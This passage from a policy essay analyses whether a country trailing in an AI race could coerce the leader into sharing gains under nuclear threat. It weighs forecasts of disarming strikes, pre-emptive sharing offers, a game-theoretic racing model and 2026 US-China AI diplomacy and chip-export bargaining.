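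Even a tenfold fall in costs looks ambitious, given Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies. They spend between 31 and 51 percent of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale does expect production costs to fall, because the prices of many components mostly reflect design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

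He also assumes that only the leader's costs fall. A laggard seven months behind would soon be able to build cheaper missiles and decoys of its own. His forecast therefore fits a race with a wide and lasting lead much better than the one between the United States and China at the end of 2026.

If he is right about such a leader, a laggard that had hoped to collect a tenth of the leader's income could eventually have to pay the leader instead. Goldstein and Salib write that a country whose AGI had disabled every other country's arsenal might demand tribute from the rest of the world and threaten to annihilate those that refused.

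| Forecast | Main assumption | A demand made now | A demand made later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon expects both sides to remain vulnerable to nuclear attack. | Threatened states can respond in time, and nobody can test a disarming strike. | Hard to believe, because the laggard's survival is not at stake | About as hard to believe, however rich the leader becomes |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to last, perhaps with dangerous intervals. | States usually adapt about as fast as AI advances. | Hard to believe, for the same reason | Easier to believe if the laggard can see that its missiles are becoming vulnerable |
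| Pimpale thinks disarming strikes could become realistic by the mid-2030s. | The leader's costs fall and the laggard's do not. | Backed by working missiles, but by little evidence of danger | Worthless once the leader can disarm the laggard |

A laggard persuaded by Pimpale would want to make its demand soon, while a leader persuaded by him would want to negotiate slowly, since the threat might disappear over ten years of talks. The laggard would probably notice, so stalling could provoke the crisis the leader hoped to avoid.

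### Offering a share before anyone threatens

The leader could instead offer a share before anyone demanded one. If AI makes the world many times richer, there should be a way to divide the gains that both countries would much prefer to war. They might still fail to agree on one, because events moved too fast or each held out for what it considered fair. Working out possible divisions early would give both governments time and help ensure that a frightened laggard always had a better option than starting a war.

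Sharing might cost a very rich leader little. If the leader's income has grown to 10,000 while the laggard's is still 150, a gift of 5 percent would leave the leader with 9,500 and raise the laggard to 650. If a nuclear war would leave the leader with 10, the gift is worth making if it lowers the chance of war by 5 percentage points. With logarithmic utility, a reduction of about 0.7 points is enough. But a laggard that was never going to start a war would also accept the gift, which would then buy the leader no safety.

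Money might not be enough, because governments often value power for its own sake. A laggard whose income had quadrupled could still resent having no say in what the leader built, especially if its citizens found this humiliating. A serious offer would therefore have to include some power, which a leader is most reluctant to give, as well as benefits.

One unusual way for the leader to share power would be to leave itself open to sabotage. Mueller lists deliberately vulnerable AI infrastructure among the measures that might reassure a rival. A laggard that could disable the leader's data centres would have a crude veto over what ran in them. But Mueller adds that such vulnerability would be hard to arrange in the United States, where private companies own most of the infrastructure and much of it has backups.

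The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that peace is easier to keep while no country can be confident of winning, as is currently the case. If it became clear who would win, the losing side might see an existential threat and turn to extreme measures, including nuclear ones. For instance, it might set off a nuclear weapon high above the leader's coast to destroy its data centres, betting that the leader would respond in kind rather than attack cities. The leader would therefore be in most danger when it became sure of victory. Drexler recommends looking for arrangements that benefit every party and building ways to verify them while the outcome is still in doubt.

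His warning assumes that a losing state would see defeat as a threat to its existence. Soviet leaders did not respond to their defeat in the Cold War with nuclear threats. But the leading state could find a modest share of its gains worth offering even if it thought a desperate response unlikely.

A promise to share could also reduce the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for racing as a game between two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

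Now suppose each country has promised to give the other 1.5 if it wins alone. A lone racer then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. Both countries can safely hold back, provided each expects the other to. If the promise were for more than 2, holding back would be better whatever the other did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their numbers matters, so the example can't show how large a real promise would have to be. The promise would also work only if both countries expected the winner to keep it, but a winner that dominated the world would have little to fear from breaking it.

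Pimpale doubts that a leader would agree to any of this. In discussing treaties to protect nuclear arsenals, he writes that a leader has no incentive to join one that benefits only the laggard. But he predicts that states worried about their arsenals would build more warheads, rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, and target their rivals' AI and chip industries. These responses would endanger the leader, so it would gain something from a treaty that prevented them.

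The more serious worry is that giving in to one nuclear-armed state would encourage others to make threats. Delaney writes that anyone who does not want the United States to give in to MAIM threats should favour a credible commitment to severe retaliation. A leader in the AI race could adopt that policy and still make an early offer, because it can refuse to share under threat without refusing to share at all. It could publish the terms before any crisis and suspend the offer to any country that made a threat.

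The laggard would still have its missiles, however, and other governments might conclude that the leader shared its gains out of fear. If only nuclear-armed states received a share, countries without nuclear weapons would have a new reason to build them. Offering similar terms to every country would avoid this but cost more. Mueller adds that rewards, like threats, have credibility problems. Rewards tend to work best when the benefits continue only while the recipient behaves well, and when neither side would gain much by breaking the agreement.

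### What governments have asked for

China has made its broadest claims on AI through diplomacy. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity through transfers of skills and technology. A year later Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would give its members a voice in governance. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, however, so the country leading the AI race can ignore the 2024 resolution.

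The United States and China have also begun to discuss advanced AI directly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments would meet by November. The dialogue will cover both the risks and the benefits of AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The governments also agreed on an incident channel for contacting each other when something goes wrong. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) cited the White House as saying that the two presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

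Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and talked about superintelligence without discussing what it meant. They also discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

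These agreements mostly concern safety and communication. To maintain guardrails and human control, each country has to restrain itself, which is usually easier to accept than handing something over. Putting "benefits" on the agenda lets China raise a claim to a share but does not oblige the United States to grant one.

China has had more success obtaining a share through trade. In April 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. In July the United States let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chips to Chinese customers, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over the magnets. Export licences suit compellence far better than missiles do, because a government can withhold them for months without unbearable harm to itself. But the United States could still restrict China's access to chips, and it tightened its limits on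 exports of advanced AI chips to China again just before the Shenzhen meeting.
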